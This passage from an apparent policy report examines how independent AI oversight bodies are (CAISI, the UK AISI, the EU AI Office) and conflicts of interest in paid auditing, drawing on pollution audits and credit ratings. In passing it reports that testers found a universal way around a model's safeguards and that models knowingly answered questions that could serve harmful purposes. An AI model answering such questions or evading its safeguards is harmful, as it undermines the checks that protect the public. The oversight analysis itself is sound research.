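EU law, by contrast, has given energy regulators more independence. The 2009 directives on electricity and gas require national regulators to make their decisions without instructions from governments or companies. German law let the federal government set the methods by which its regulator calculated charges for using the energy networks. The European Commission challenged this at the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in *Commission v Germany* (C-718/18) in September 2021 that it broke EU law. The regulator had to be free to choose the methods itself, within the directives' limits.

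Germany argued, much as Roberts did, that democracy requires an unbroken chain of responsibility from voters, through parliament and ministers, to the officials who exercise public power. The court replied that a democracy can have public bodies outside the ministers' chain of command, as long as they obey the law and courts can review their decisions. Germany changed its law at the end of 2023.

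The EU's system solves part of the commitment problem, because no national government can repeal an EU directive on its own. EU law can also limit governments' ability to remove officials by abolishing their agency. Spain merged its telecommunications regulator into a larger body in 2013 and ended the terms of the regulator's president and a board member early. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that a merger alone did not justify the early dismissals unless national law had safeguards for the officials' independence.

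The strength of this protection depends on the EU legislation behind it. The energy directives contain detailed rules on terms of office and budgets. The AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce it to act independently and without bias, but doesn't set comparable terms of office for their leaders. None of this protects a regulator from the EU's own institutions. The Commission, for example, can give instructions to the staff of its AI Office.

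### Later jobs and published reasons

Limits on later employment are meant to make officials less tempted by future jobs while they are still in office. American law, for example, bars the senior examiner of a large bank from working for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. The examiner can still join a rival or a firm that advises the bank. The loophole would be smaller in AI, because there are few frontier companies and a ban could name them all, but such a ban would also rule out most of the employers who want a tester's skills. Paying former staff during the ban would make it fairer and make the regulator's jobs easier to fill.

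Lobbying bans that rest only on a president's order are easy to undo. In January 2017 Trump ordered his appointees to promise not to lobby their former agencies for five years. He cancelled the order on his last night in office in January 2021, releasing them from the promise. The ban would have given any official who expected this no reason to behave differently while in office.

A duty to publish reasons can protect a policy even when officials have no protection from dismissal. In 1981 the Reagan administration's road safety agency, whose head the president could dismiss, cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not properly explained its decision, partly because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The administration could still change the policy, but it had to give better reasons.

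This duty is limited because courts mainly review what an agency does. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. An AI regulator that quietly stopped testing for a particular danger might never have to explain why. Legislators could close much of this gap by requiring it to publish a reasoned decision on every frontier model, including those it chose not to test. Courts, journalists and foreign evaluators could then check those decisions.

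### A departure in London

The British government put pressure on its competition regulator without changing the regulator's legal protections. In January 2025 Marcus Bokkerink left as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) before his term ended. Ministers had been pressing regulators to do more for economic growth. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said Bokkerink had recognised it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction. His interim replacement was Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon in Britain.

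Because Bokkerink resigned, the government never had to show grounds for removing him, and no court ruled on whether it had any. Legal protection allows an official in his position to refuse to go, but most people would probably leave anyway, because staying means leading an organisation that needs the government's support for its budget and future powers.

The effect on the CMA's decisions is harder to establish. The agency soon promised faster and more predictable merger reviews, as ministers wanted, but it had started rethinking its approach before Bokkerink left. Separate groups of independent experts, rather than the chair, decide the most serious merger cases. One such group was investigating cloud computing, where Amazon and Microsoft are the largest suppliers. In July 2025 it recommended that the CMA consider using its new powers over both companies, so Gurr's appointment evidently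 didn't stop an unwelcome finding about his former employer. Bokkerink's departure may have had more effect on the chairs of other regulators, who had seen a colleague lose his job over his agency's direction.

### Why some agencies survive attack

The regulator in the power plant example was safe because the consequences of overruling it would have been too serious for ministers. Courts can impose some of those consequences and the public can impose the rest. Both helped the Federal Reserve. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority in Cook's case, warned that uncertainty about its independence could destabilise the economy. A president who attacks the Federal Reserve may face consequences within hours, because investors who expect politicians to control interest rates can demand higher returns on government debt. Democratic senators and anti-monopoly campaigners objected to the FTC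 dismissals, but no market reaction forced Trump to reconsider.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) and *Reputation and Power* (2010) that an agency gains freedom when many different groups believe it does something valuable that nobody else could do as well. Politicians then defer to the agency because overruling it would anger its supporters. On this account, an agency's freedom depends less on its statute than on what doctors, journalists, companies and voters think of it.

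The president can dismiss the head of the FDA at any time, yet for decades politicians rarely overruled the agency on individual medicines. Much of the FDA's reputation came from its handling of a sedative called thalidomide. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe. Thousands of babies in other countries were born with severe defects because their mothers had taken it. Kelsey became a national hero, and in 1962 Congress gave the FDA stronger powers.

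Carpenter's account supports the argument that legal insulation easily fails without allies. In 1980 the FTC had as much protection against dismissal as it ever would, but it had angered powerful industries and had too few supporters in Congress to save its proposal. Insulation may even leave an agency with fewer allies, because officials who feel safe have less reason to explain their work to the people who might defend them.

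But allies want things in return. AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988 because it was keeping experimental drugs from dying people, and the agency later made some of those drugs available sooner. Many people think this improved the agency. Its 2016 approval of eteplirsen, a drug for the fatal muscle disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is harder to defend. Families of boys with the disease had campaigned for the drug, and a senior FDA official approved it over the objections of the agency's own reviewers, who thought the evidence too weak. An AI regulator would face similar demands. Intelligence agencies might defend it but want its findings kept secret, while business customers might value its approval and want it quickly.

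The risk is smaller when an agency has several kinds of ally, since it can then disappoint one and survive. Carpenter also stresses this diversity of support. But reputation has limits. In 2025, the Trump administration cut thousands of jobs at the FDA and forced out its top vaccine official, Peter Marks. A president who doesn't depend on an agency's supporters can ignore them, and an agency without legal protection then has little else to defend it.

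An AI regulator would also find it harder to earn a reputation like the FDA's. Americans could see what Kelsey had prevented because other countries had approved thalidomide. AI companies usually release a model in many countries at about the same time. If a regulator made a company fix a dangerous model before release, often nobody in any country would have used the unfixed version, and the public might never learn what it had avoided. A new AI regulator will therefore probably need its legal protections most in its early years, when it has few defenders and little evidence of the harm it has prevented.

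## How exposed are the government bodies that oversee AI to political pressure?

The American testing centre, CAISI, never had the protections that the FTC lost in 2026. Congress has passed no law establishing it, and its director has no fixed term. Its short history shows that a government can change a lot about a safety evaluator without breaking any rule.

### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department announced the centre as the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. Trump cancelled the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The institute stayed open, but within a month its staff were at risk. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described press reports that the administration was about to fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly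 3,400 employees. The reported cuts targeted people on probation, which typically lasts a year. Because the institute was so new, this could have removed most of its staff without anyone having to argue against testing AI. The institute also lacked a permanent head to defend it, since NIST's director had left at the start of the year and the institute's own director had just announced her departure.

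In June 2025 the Commerce Department kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that earlier governments had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone. Testing continued under the new name, and by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*.

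The third name followed the order on "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) dates to 29 September 2026. A new name doesn't change test results, but the president could make this change without anyone's agreement. Congress would normally have to agree to change a name written into a statute.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, then almost immediately replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department changed its mind, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the White House stepped in to remove him four days into the job. A Commerce official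 said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Unnamed officials told reporters that they had not been told of the appointment.

Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared it a "supply chain risk". Transformer attributes the removal partly to this hostility. A more respectable objection was that Burns would have been testing his recent employer's models, but the Commerce official didn't mention this, and Burns could have stood aside from those tests. If the dispute was the real reason, a candidate's chance of running the centre depended on whether the president was in a dispute with their former employer.

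Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as the centre's acting director. He already had a large agency to run, and an acting director is easy to replace. The centre still had no permanent head in November, the Associated Press reported.

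### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had restricted the centre. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, responded to the report in a letter dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He had read that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and he asked the White House to let it publish "to the extent possible". Budd argued that open findings help other researchers. He also cited the centre's reports warning American businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

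The newspaper's headline linked the restriction to national-security concerns. In Executive Order 14409, signed a week earlier, Trump told the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The head of one of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some secrecy is reasonable, but officials could have removed the details that would help attackers and published the rest. A complete halt also blocks harmless findings, such as a comparison showing that an American model is less capable than its maker claims.

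The order also showed how quickly the administration's position could change. In May, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that new models should go through a process that proves them safe, "just like an FDA drug". The June order did not require this. Developers may give the government up to 30 days of early access, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

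As far as the Associated Press could establish, the centre had not resumed publishing its model evaluations by early November. Members of Congress had been asking why since August, and the White House didn't answer the reporters' specific questions. The centre still releases other work. Its November draft on uplift explains how to run a test but doesn't assess any particular model. The centre also developed a chemistry test with Scale AI, but Scale published the results, which covered about 30 frontier models. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway.

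This useful information reached the public despite the restriction on the centre. But Scale sells testing to companies and governments, and its head of policy said it could build similar tests in any field the government cares about. A contractor hoping for that work has reason not to embarrass the administration. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart had published their joint tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models under their own names.

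The centre also had little influence on the government's biggest decisions about AI. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that the centre played only a minor part. It seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the company had to take it offline, and Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. But the outcome depended on a struggle among the president's chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, business leaders and others. Protecting the centre's findings from interference would have made little difference, because the people making the decisions could ignore them.

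### Closer to the president

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information carried by CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Budd had addressed his letter to these two men. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited both to help manage the centre. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department made the move necessary. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

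Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. They may be right, since few people listened to it before. Critics fear that officials will alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Informal reporting makes this harder to detect, because a conversation may leave no written instruction that Congress or a journalist could request. Neither the plan nor the reporting arrangement proves that anyone has changed a result.

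Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" above the agencies, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Trump said the force would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

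The White House has released few details about the Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter that gives the group 120 days to send the president a report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The group will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. These tasks don't give it power to inspect a company or block a release. Some members have powers through their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson, one of three vice chairs, runs the FTC, which can sue companies, but the president can now dismiss him at will.

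Clayton, who used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to the way it and the Federal Reserve manage risk as a model for AI. Both bodies have statutes, permanent staff and legal powers, whereas the president can end Clayton's group at any time. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that Congress had not authorised the group. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy organisation, told the Associated Press that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge treats AI safety as a matter for secret executive decisions, at the expense of consumer protection and civil rights.

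### What would a law protect?

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would establish the centre in law and raise its funding to $20 million. The centre now has about $15 million a year, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. A statute would stop a president from closing the centre by decree, and a more secure future might help it recruit. But Transformer describes the bill as essentially letting the centre continue its current work with more stability. The bill would not obviously have prevented Burns's removal, the halt to publication or the new reporting lines. Congress can also defund a body that exists in law, as it did with its own technology office in 1995.

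A larger draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, though Congress would still have to vote the money each year. The draft would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license the private auditors that AI companies would have to hire. This would give the centre a role that companies couldn't decline. But the move might also be a loss, since the centre would leave an agency with a long reputation for neutral technical work and still answer to the same secretary.

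Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to another department, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. Transformer names Energy, State and War, the current title of the Defense Department. Each has relevant expertise, but two also have interests of their own. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The military wants to use the companies' models, and it was in a dispute with Anthropic over that use when Burns lost his job. A tester working for the Defense Department then would have found it hard to convince anyone that a bad report on Anthropic was purely technical.

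The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to test them, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model. But a developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline, so a president who wanted a particular model released could leave the reviewers short of staff and wait. The president also chooses the NSA's director, so the bill would solve the problem of access without making the reviewers any more independent.

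A duty to publish would have addressed what went wrong at the centre. If the law required a public report within 90 days of every test, with dangerous details in a classified annex for Congress, officials who wanted to suppress a finding would have to break the law or persuade Congress to change it. Congress could also require the Senate to confirm the director. A general federal law would then limit how long an acting director could serve, usually to 210 days. Neither measure depends on stopping the president from dismissing officials, which the Supreme Court has made difficult.

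The elections of November 2026 made such measures more likely but not easy. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Democrats fit Moe's description of a majority that wants to protect a policy from someone else's control. However, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so they would need many Republicans. The new committee chairs could open an investigation without the president's signature and demand the centre's unpublished evaluations long before any of these bills became law.

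### Britain: close to ministers, but still publishing

On paper, AISI is about as exposed as the American centre. Ministers created it without a statute and can change its task without one. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or disinformation. It is also close to the head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the Cabinet Office has housed it since July 2026.

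Yet AISI still produces findings that companies might not want. In April 2026 its testers took six hours to find a universal way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its own tests confirmed that they worked. AISI couldn't properly check the final version before release. It had no legal power to insist on doing so, and in this case that mattered more than anything ministers did.

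One reason for the difference between the two institutes is that AISI has, according to Transformer, a far larger budget and more than three times the staff. Another is that British law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit, and a minister can't normally sack an official for an unwelcome report. The third, which may matter most, is that nearly all the companies AISI tests are American, so a British minister has less national pride at stake when one of their models fails. This protection is limited, because British ministers also want these companies to invest in the country, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. It would disappear if Britain gained a frontier company of its own that ministers were determined to protect.

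### The EU AI Office and trade pressure

The AI Office is the only one of the three with legal enforcement powers. Besides testing models and fining companies, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which protects the Office from, say, a French minister seeking lenient treatment for a French company.

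The EU's AI Office is exposed to pressure from the rest of the European Commission. It is a department within the Commission, not a separate agency, and the 27 commissioners, some of whom are responsible for trade, industry or defence, make major decisions collectively. In September 2025 the Commission was about to fine Google for abusing its position in online advertising. According to press reports, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, held up the decision because the EU was waiting for the United States to lower its tariffs on European cars. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later, but a delay of even a few days could matter more for an AI model that is about to go on sale.

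The pressure has sometimes been open. In Brussels that November, Lutnick, whose department runs the American testing centre, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to softer EU rules for technology companies. A commissioner deciding whether to fine an American AI company would therefore have to consider the effect on steelworkers as well as safety. An enforcement agency outside the Commission, with a duty to consider only the AI Act, would find it easier to ignore such an offer, but it would also have less political backing if Washington retaliated.

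The same month, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The postponement became law in July 2026, days before many of the duties were due to start. They now begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Commission said the delay was needed because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This was a real problem, and the change applies to every company, so it looks more like a general revision of the rules than a favour to particular companies. But American officials and many companies had also been demanding weaker rules, and an outsider can't tell how much that pressure influenced the decision. The duties for general-purpose models, which the AI Office enforces, stayed in force.

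### What Article 70 asks of national authorities

National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules. Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to have at least one *notifying authority*, which oversees the bodies that certify products, and at least one *market surveillance authority*, which checks AI systems already on sale or in use. Both kinds of authority must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments must give them adequate money, equipment and permanently available staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Every two years, each government must report to the Commission on whether those resources are sufficient.

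Article 70 of the AI Act sets no length of term and no grounds for dismissal, and it doesn't expressly forbid instructions from ministers. EU data protection law is stronger. It requires "complete independence", bans instructions from anyone, gives authorities a separate public budget, and allows a member's dismissal only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job. The AI Act applies similar protections only to authorities overseeing certain sensitive uses, including police and border control.

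Countries have therefore made quite different choices. The German government's bill gives most of the work to the Federal Network Agency, the energy regulator that the EU's Court of Justice freed from government instructions in 2021. Spain created a new AI agency, but its founding decree makes a political appointee in the digital ministry its president. The court may one day have to decide whether such an arrangement is "independent" under Article 70.

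The postponement weakens these authorities in practice, although it doesn't change their legal status. Many governments had already missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them. Finance ministers can now more easily justify a delay in paying for inspectors, who would have few rules to enforce. If Carpenter is right that agencies gain their freedom through their reputations, these authorities will have to wait longer to start building a reputation.

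The table compares the bodies' positions at the start of December 2026.

| Body | Legal basis | Who appoints and dismisses | Who funds | Power to compel companies | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Executive decision; no statute of its own | Commerce Department, with White House involvement | Congress, yearly, plus a temporary loan | None | White House reportedly halted model evaluations in June 2026 |
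| Super Intelligence Force (United States) | President's decision | President | No details released | None announced | Reports to the president |
| AISI (United Kingdom) | Ministers' decision; no statute | Civil service, within the Cabinet Office | Government | None | Publishes findings, but ministers could restrict this |
| AI Office (EU) | Commission decision of 2024; powers from the AI Act | Commission | EU budget | Information, testing, restrictions on models, fines | Commission decides, within confidentiality rules |
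| National authorities (EU) | National law, under Article 70 | Varies; the Article sets no terms of office | National governments, which must provide adequate resources | Inspections and penalties for AI systems; the Commission handles general-purpose models | Varies, within confidentiality rules |

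## What happens when the audited company pays the auditor?

A president can order CAISI to stop publishing but has no such power over private auditors, who depend on their clients instead. Under Fathom's plan for IVOs, each AI developer would choose and pay the organisation that checks it. Accountants, credit rating agencies and pollution auditors have worked this way for decades, and researchers have measured how this affects their reports.

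### When leniency pays

An auditor who finds a serious problem can report it and risk losing the client, or play it down and risk exposure. Playing it down pays if

d × V > q × P

Here V is the profit the auditor expects from the client's future fees, and d is how much a harsh report raises the chance that the client leaves. The chance that someone exposes a lenient report is q, and P is what exposure would cost the auditor in fines and lost business.

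Suppose, using invented numbers, that a client is worth $5 million in future profit to its auditor, and that a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points. The auditor's expected loss from honesty is $2 million. If a lenient report has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $20 million, the expected penalty is only $1 million, so the auditor makes more money by being lenient. A regulator could reverse this by re-checking enough audits to push the chance of exposure above 10 per cent, or by raising the penalty above $40 million. It could also forbid the client to change auditors, which would cut the expected loss from honesty to zero.

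Competition between auditors makes it easier for an unhappy client to leave. It also lowers fees, so each client is worth less. This slightly reduces the temptation to go easy on a client, but it also reduces the penalty for being caught, because an auditor with small profits has less to lose. In this table, the auditor has four clients and would lose them all if it were caught, because it would lose its licence.

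| Rival auditors | Extra chance of losing the client after a harsh report | Future profit per client | Expected loss from a harsh report | Expected penalty for a lenient one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $8m | $0 | $1.6m |
| A few | 40% | $5m | $2m | $1m |
| Many | 80% | $3m | $2.4m | $0.6m |

The formula leaves out conscience, and many auditors would report the problem regardless of the consequences for themselves. But in a competitive market, they would tend to lose clients to auditors who wouldn't report it.

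### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The firm measures the plant's air and water pollution in three seasons and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays it. The scheme already had safeguards that reformers often recommend for other industries. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

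*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards hadn't worked. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

With the regulator's help, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under a different system for two years:

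- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditor's readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched the re-checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

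The colleges also made surprise re-checks at plants that had stayed under the old system, which showed how inaccurate ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings, but only 19 per cent of the re-check readings, fell just under the limit, where a plant looks legal without looking suspiciously clean.

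Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new system cut this by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors signing up.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings roughly halves it. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within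 the legal limit barely moved. Honest audits probably had most effect on the worst polluters because the regulator was more likely to act against them. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of cases just above the limit.

The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of it. Pay for accuracy may have helped, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when that pay began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Re-checks may also have helped. Auditors who had recently had one became more accurate at plants under the old system as well, presumably because they realised those audits could be re-checked too.

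Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts of the Gujarat reform would work well separately. An auditor who earns more but faces no re-checks can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even with re-checks. Random assignment helps little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. A government that only set up a common fund for AI audits would be trying one part of what worked in Gujarat.

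The gains might also fade. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges could eventually have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking. Pollution is also easier to re-check than AI safety. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later, and if the two readings are far apart, someone has probably made a mistake or lied. But two honest teams can test the same AI model and disagree because one was better at drawing out the model's abilities.

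### Garages that pass more cars

In New York State, drivers choose the garage that tests their car's exhaust. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, found that garages with more competitors passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing the customer's car, so d in the formula rises with competition. The researchers couldn't re-measure each car, so their evidence of leniency is less direct than the evidence from Gujarat.

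They also found that where the law restricts the price of a test, new garages use leniency to win customers. Fixing auditors' fees while clients still choose the auditor could therefore do harm, because auditors who can't compete on price may compete on leniency.

### Who pays for credit ratings?

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. Investors rely on the grades and originally paid for them. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for subscribers to pass ratings on. Moody's switched in 1970, and its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), followed in 1974.

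Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average and the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this increase saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit, the bonds on which an agency had most to gain by pleasing the client.

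A reply, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), argues that the higher ratings were better informed. After the switch, the agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to those that charged investors. This is plausible because agencies consider a company's private information only if the company pays them. Both accounts could be partly right, since a client that pays its auditor gives it more information and also a reason to be lenient.

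*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) measures the pressure on rating agencies in dollars, using loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. Under a loan that Disney arranged in 2005, a cut from A+ to A cost the company nothing, but a further cut to A− could cost it about $225,000 a year. Agencies were slower to downgrade a company when the next step down would be expensive for it. A typical increase in the cost of a downgrade (one standard deviation) lowered the quarterly chance of one by 0.67 percentage points, about one-fourth of the average rate. This reluctance was strongest with the agencies' most profitable clients.

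Herpfer and Maturana compare the same loan at different times, so the pattern is hard to explain by safer companies choosing such loans. It stayed much the same from 2001 to 2016 and showed no sign of weakening after Moody's and S&P settled with the US government over their part in the financial crisis and renewed their promises of impartial ratings. The settlements were a large P in the formula, but they concerned ratings of complex mortgage products. An analyst rating an ordinary company may have seen little chance of a similar case, which would leave q close to zero.

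### More agencies, worse ratings?

Regulators long hoped that more competition would improve credit ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this idea using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. The paper used nearly 20,000 company ratings from 1995 to 2006 to examine how Moody's and S&P behaved where Fitch had gained market share.

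Companies' credit ratings were higher where Fitch had a larger market share. A share one standard deviation larger went with a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−, for about one company in five, or one in nine after stricter adjustments. The ratings were also less useful for predicting default. Companies with low "speculative" grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with higher "investment" grades where Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was large.

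Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, reexamined this question and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for hidden differences between industries. The damage from competition among agencies is therefore disputed, at least for ordinary company bonds. It may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, reports that Moody's and S&P became more generous after Fitch gained market share but stricter after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to raise ratings to win business.

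### Mortgage securities before 2008

The worst failure of paid credit ratings involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank pooled many debts, often home loans, and sold claims on the pool in slices called tranches. The lower tranches took the first losses, so the top one could earn an AAA rating even if many of the debts were risky. A larger AAA tranche made the CDO more valuable to the bank, which paid the rating agency.

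In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs rated by a leading agency. The agency had a model for calculating how large the AAA tranche could safely be, but it often allowed a larger one. In a working-paper version covering CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, they found that AAA tranches were on average 12.1 per cent larger than the model implied. CDOs that did badly in the model tended to get the biggest increases.

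An analyst may have good reason to adjust a model, such as knowing something it leaves out. But CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, which is hard to explain if the adjustments reflected better information. Duflo and colleagues mention another finding by Griffin and Tang, that an agency's internal surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them, so the agency evidently had the skill to rate them better.

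According to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) backed by home loans and similar assets accounted for 42 per cent of the write-downs by financial institutions worldwide. Citigroup alone had written down $34.1 billion on them by October 2008.

An issuer can get an inflated rating by *shopping*, which means collecting several opinions and using the best one, or an agency can *cater* to the issuer by relaxing its own standards. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang conclude in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that shopping alone can't explain the ratings of CDOs before the crisis.

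Shopping still deserves attention in AI because it does damage even when every auditor is honest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is dangerous and each of three honest auditors has a 20 per cent chance of missing the danger. A developer that hires one at random has a 20 per cent chance of a favourable report. If it can get a preliminary view from all three and then hire the most favourable, its chance rises to about 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³), assuming the auditors' mistakes are independent. Re-checking the hired auditor's work might find nothing improper, but requiring the developer to disclose every auditor it consulted would help.

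Raymond McDaniel, who ran Moody's parent company, doubted that the users of credit ratings would demand better ones. In a 2007 internal memo, discussed in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014), he wrote that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want the bonds they already own downgraded.

### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

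Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006) think that auditors mostly become lenient without deciding to, whereas the formula treats leniency as a decision. They argue that an auditor who works closely with a client comes to see its accounts as the client does, through many small judgements that each seem reasonable at the time. They call this "moral seduction". Fines would do little to prevent it, because an auditor who believes her own report doesn't expect anyone to find it wrong.

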